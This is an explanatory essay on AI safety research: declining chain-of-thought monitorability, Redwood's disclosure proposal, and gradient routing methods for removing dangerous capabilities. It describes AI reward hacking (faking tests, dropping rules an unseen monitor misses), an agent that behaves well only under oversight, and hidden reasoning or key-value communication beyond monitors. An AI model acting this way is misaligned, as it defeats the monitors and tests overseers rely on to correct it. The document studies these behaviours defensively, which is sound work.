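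The system card says that a similar decline in later models would soon leave OpenAI much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. In his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The decline continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says OpenAI reported that such monitoring worked less well on the new model than on the original Astra in some tests.

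The subject also divided OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, the company fired three members of its safety department, including Korbak, who said he believed he was fired for warning about monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and had not been fired for raising safety concerns. In a joint letter, the three argued that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

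### Redwood's disclosure proposal

OpenAI already has information that could settle much of the dispute. On 10 September, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things.

The first is to report regularly, with outside verification, how much unwritten reasoning their architectures might allow. Redwood suggests using opaque serial depth, which Sheffield and colleagues had adapted for this purpose. The outside evaluators could interview employees without needing to see the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false claims. A company could instead compare how much a new design improves performance without written reasoning with how much it improves performance overall.

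The second is to publish evidence about how well monitoring works and let outside experts check it, for example every six months and whenever a new technique greatly increases depth. The evidence would include stress tests in which researchers train a model to hide its reasoning and see whether it succeeds. The third is to publish a policy on which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would show that an architecture is safe, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance.

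A single depth figure would describe Astra only at its current setting, so it would not have answered Greenblatt's question about the dial. In its first request, Redwood asks more broadly for enough information to judge what an architecture could allow. Depth is also an incomplete measure because, as Redwood notes, agents could communicate in a worrying way by sharing stored keys and values without adding much depth.

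The proposal also covers internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Existing European rules apply later in development. TNW explains that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's evaluations and safety measures by the time the model reaches the market. By then the company has already chosen the architecture and paid for the training. Redwood points out that dropping a design is cheaper early in research.

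## Gradient routing: assigning a capability to chosen weights

Looping a transformer's layers changes its computation graph, but engineers can also keep the graph fixed and change the training rule so that chosen weights learn from chosen data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a way to make a dangerous capability form in a known part of the network, so that developers can then delete that part.

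Developers then don't have to search a finished model for the capability and its backups, but they still have to check whether it formed only in the weights they chose.

### One training step with two kinds of data

At each step of ordinary training, the program works out the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

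$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\; m_i(z)\,\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $z$ is the example, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m_i(z)$ is 1 if this example may update the weight and 0 otherwise. The prediction still uses the whole network.

Consider a network with one input that is 1 for general text and another that is 1 for virology. Two neurons, R and F, each have a weight for each input, and the network adds up their outputs. All four weights start at 0, the right output is always 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5. The developers want the virology capability to be stored in F's weights.

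On the first virology example, the output is 0, 1 too low. Ordinary training raises both neurons' virology weights to 0.5. The output is then correct, but deleting F would only halve it. With gradient routing, the mask blocks the update to R, so only F's weight rises to 0.5. Two more virology examples raise it to 0.875, and deleting F returns the output to 0.

If both neurons learn from general text, F ends up with half of the general ability, and deleting F damages the model. Developers can repair the damage with a little training afterward, or prevent it by switching F off whenever the model trains on general text.

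### Absorption

Now suppose a virology passage has no label, so both neurons may learn from it. F already brings the output to 0.875, which leaves an error of 0.125, and each neuron's weight rises by only 0.0625. If developers then delete F, only the other neuron's 0.0625 remains. With data filtering, developers discard the labelled examples before training, so the network starts with an output of 0 on the unlabelled passage and learns it in full.

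Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing creates features in the chosen region, and that these features help predict related text that nobody labelled. This reduces the error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly towards learning the same features. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, makes a similar argument, and a commenter on the essay called this claim the main crux. In the small network, absorption follows from the arithmetic because virology is a single input. In a real model, an unlabelled passage may contain facts that the chosen region hasn't learned, and the other weights may learn them.

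In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues used the training rule alone to give one coordinate of the residual stream a meaning, and the effect spread to related words. They trained a 20-layer model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only that coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with the coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

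### The first tests of deletion

Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove a capability from a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They targeted stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree", which made up one fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers and routed selected tokens from the forest stories to these neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories.

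When every forest story had a label, data filtering was the hardest method to reverse by retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the forest-story capability than filtering did, both before and after this retraining. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

They compared this with DEMix, a design in which labelled forest stories had their own MLPs, which didn't run on any other text. Deleting these MLPs worked only when every forest story was labelled, because otherwise the main MLPs learned from the unlabelled ones. This suggests that the chosen region must be active on unlabelled text to absorb anything from it.

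In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage did not yet appear specific to biology. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and for up to 20 steps on two biology passages. This brought the loss to within 0.03 of its original value on web text, but left it 0.18 higher on biology. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation gave almost the same result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

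A third experiment used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with two goal squares, a diamond to reach and a ghost to avoid. The training program could tell the two squares apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek a nearby ghost otherwise.

The routed agent had a separate expert for each goal, the diamond and the ghost. When the program could identify the square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned. Cloud and colleagues then used only the diamond expert. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. However, the task was very simple, and the method works only if the agent can still act sensibly without the ghost expert.

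### Selective gradient masking

Data filtering is the obvious alternative to routing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. This reduced the model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful capabilities. But filtering depends on identifying harmful text accurately. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). At a setting that catches 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous, and filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data.

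Shilov and colleagues, in a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, developed a stricter form of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. The original method masks the error signal as it passes back through a neuron. This also changes the updates to earlier layers, and it still lets the weights that carry a neuron's output back to the residual stream learn from the routed text. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. It treats text in three ways:

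- On text labelled as the target subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the designated weights learn.
- On text labelled as general, the program switches the designated weights off and the others learn.
- On unlabelled text, all the weights are active and all of them learn.

The researchers first trained a 64-million-weight model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To measure leakage, they worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the deletion. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, their model had read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000:

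$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With gradient routing, leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, though it was higher in smaller models. Gradient routing also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. Spanish is unusually easy to isolate, since many of its words never appear in English.

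Biology is harder to separate from other subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia articles, labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. As intended, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given loss on other subjects. It was better than the strictly filtered model at the related subjects, because it had trained on them. Masking made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient.

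The researchers then fine-tuned each model on half biology text and half other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. They included RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
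| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was therefore seven times harder to reverse than RMU and about as hard as filtering. Part of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of the same general ability, the two recovered similarly in the later stages of fine-tuning.

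They also tested absorption more directly, by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each group of weights. Spanish text mostly changed the designated weights, and English text mostly changed the others. But Spanish changed the other weights only a little less than English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

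### Larger models and several capabilities

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. A developer could leave the virology modules on for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

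In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues report how well a model predicts each subject as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their combined training compute. With half of the labels missing, its ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

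When the labels were complete, GRAM didn't clearly beat the simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. The simpler method worked about as well in the main experiment, but GRAM did better when several modules were on at once. When half of the labels were missing, LoRA had the same ratio as filtering, 0.85.

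Deletion removed more capability from larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. The largest models were each trained only once. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They added two sets of neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, only the set to be deleted learned from it.

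In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return its solution with the code that tested it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed or by removing the rule that each number be used once. The monitor detected the first method but never the second. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped faking the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, cheating fell almost to zero after the deletion. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. Without routing, a model with the same added neurons still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

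This is good evidence that routing can work in an 8-billion-weight model, but it isn't evidence of absorption. The model had already learned to earn the full reward by faking the test, so training put little pressure on it to explore the other hacks, and they never emerged. That explanation can't apply to a second experiment, which trained Qwen3-32B to imitate a fixed set of solutions to coding tasks. Half of the solutions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data and 80% for a model trained without routing. However, each method had only one training run, and without that prompt the models from most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks.

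Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, update sizes didn't separate the two sets of neurons as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

### Entangled and rebuilt capabilities

Some dangerous capabilities share most of their machinery with useful ones. For example, Cloud and colleagues describe a network that learned to compress and redraw only the digits 0 to 4 but could also redraw 5 to 9 quite accurately. Similarly, a model that understands vaccines has much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably damage another, but they argue that routing could remove a narrower set of abilities than a filter broad enough to be effective. The Wikipedia experiment gives this some support, since the masked model kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strictly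 filtered one.

A model may also infer what developers have removed. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-weight model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, assigning each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article, but some survived. A model retrained without the article could also predict the surviving facts, presumably from related text. This is the right result for a copyright claim, but deleting every explicit description of a weapon might not be enough if general chemistry and biology supply the missing steps.

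An attacker could instead put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering, and recommend using it alongside other defences. In a LessWrong discussion of GRAM, one commenter argued that removing the knowledge would still help, because the attacker would have to supply a large amount of virology, which a company running the model on its own servers could notice in the prompts. A company can't monitor prompts this way when other people run the published weights on their own computers.

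### Dependence on labels

Routing needs fewer labels than filtering, but absorption can't make up for every kind of missing label. Shilov and colleagues (in the Spanish experiment) and Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the text that kept its labels was representative of the text that lost them. A real classifier might find textbook virology but miss the same knowledge in laboratory notes or in another language. If the features that form in the designated weights don't help with the missed text, the other weights will learn from it.

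Ward and colleagues tested such gaps in small models. In one task, a model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers made the model say "indeed" consistently. With routing, the model learned both the flagged and the unflagged habits in the neurons meant for deletion. The words are nearly interchangeable, so the features behind one should carry over to another. Across six such tasks, in which the researchers also used a penalty for part of the training, routing reduced hacking more than any other method tested. Ward and colleagues say that routing can fail when what the model learns from detected hacks doesn't generalise to undetected ones. It can also weaken the useful ability, because the model may store part of it in the neurons that developers delete.

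### Evidence that a capability is where designers put it

A strict mask guarantees that labelled text never directly changes the protected weights, but the guarantee doesn't cover what those weights learn from unlabelled text. GRAM lacks even this guarantee because its shared weights also learn from some of the labelled text. In the 800-million-weight model, they did so half of the time.

If deleting the designated weights makes the model worse at the subject, that is weak evidence, as the first virology experiment showed. The damage must be much greater for that subject than for others, and greater than the damage from deleting a similar number of other weights. Switching a module back on is also a useful check. Roland and colleagues found that gradually restoring one returned performance on its subject to the ordinary model's level and left general performance unchanged. But this shows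 only that the module supplies what is missing. The remaining weights could still contain enough knowledge of the subject for an attacker to build on.

The most direct test is to look for the capability in those remaining weights. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for all the other digits, so the second half contained almost no information about them.

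For a language model, the closest equivalent is to fine-tune the model after the deletion and see how quickly the capability returns. That speed should be compared with the speed in a model that never saw the subject, even in unlabelled text. The amount of fine-tuning also matters. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their main test, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

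Researchers would also have to test the capability itself. The experiments on removing knowledge during pretraining mostly measured how well models predicted text, and a model can become worse at predicting virology papers but still answer a dangerous question. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. Roland and colleagues tested larger ones but don't know whether the separation would persist after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.
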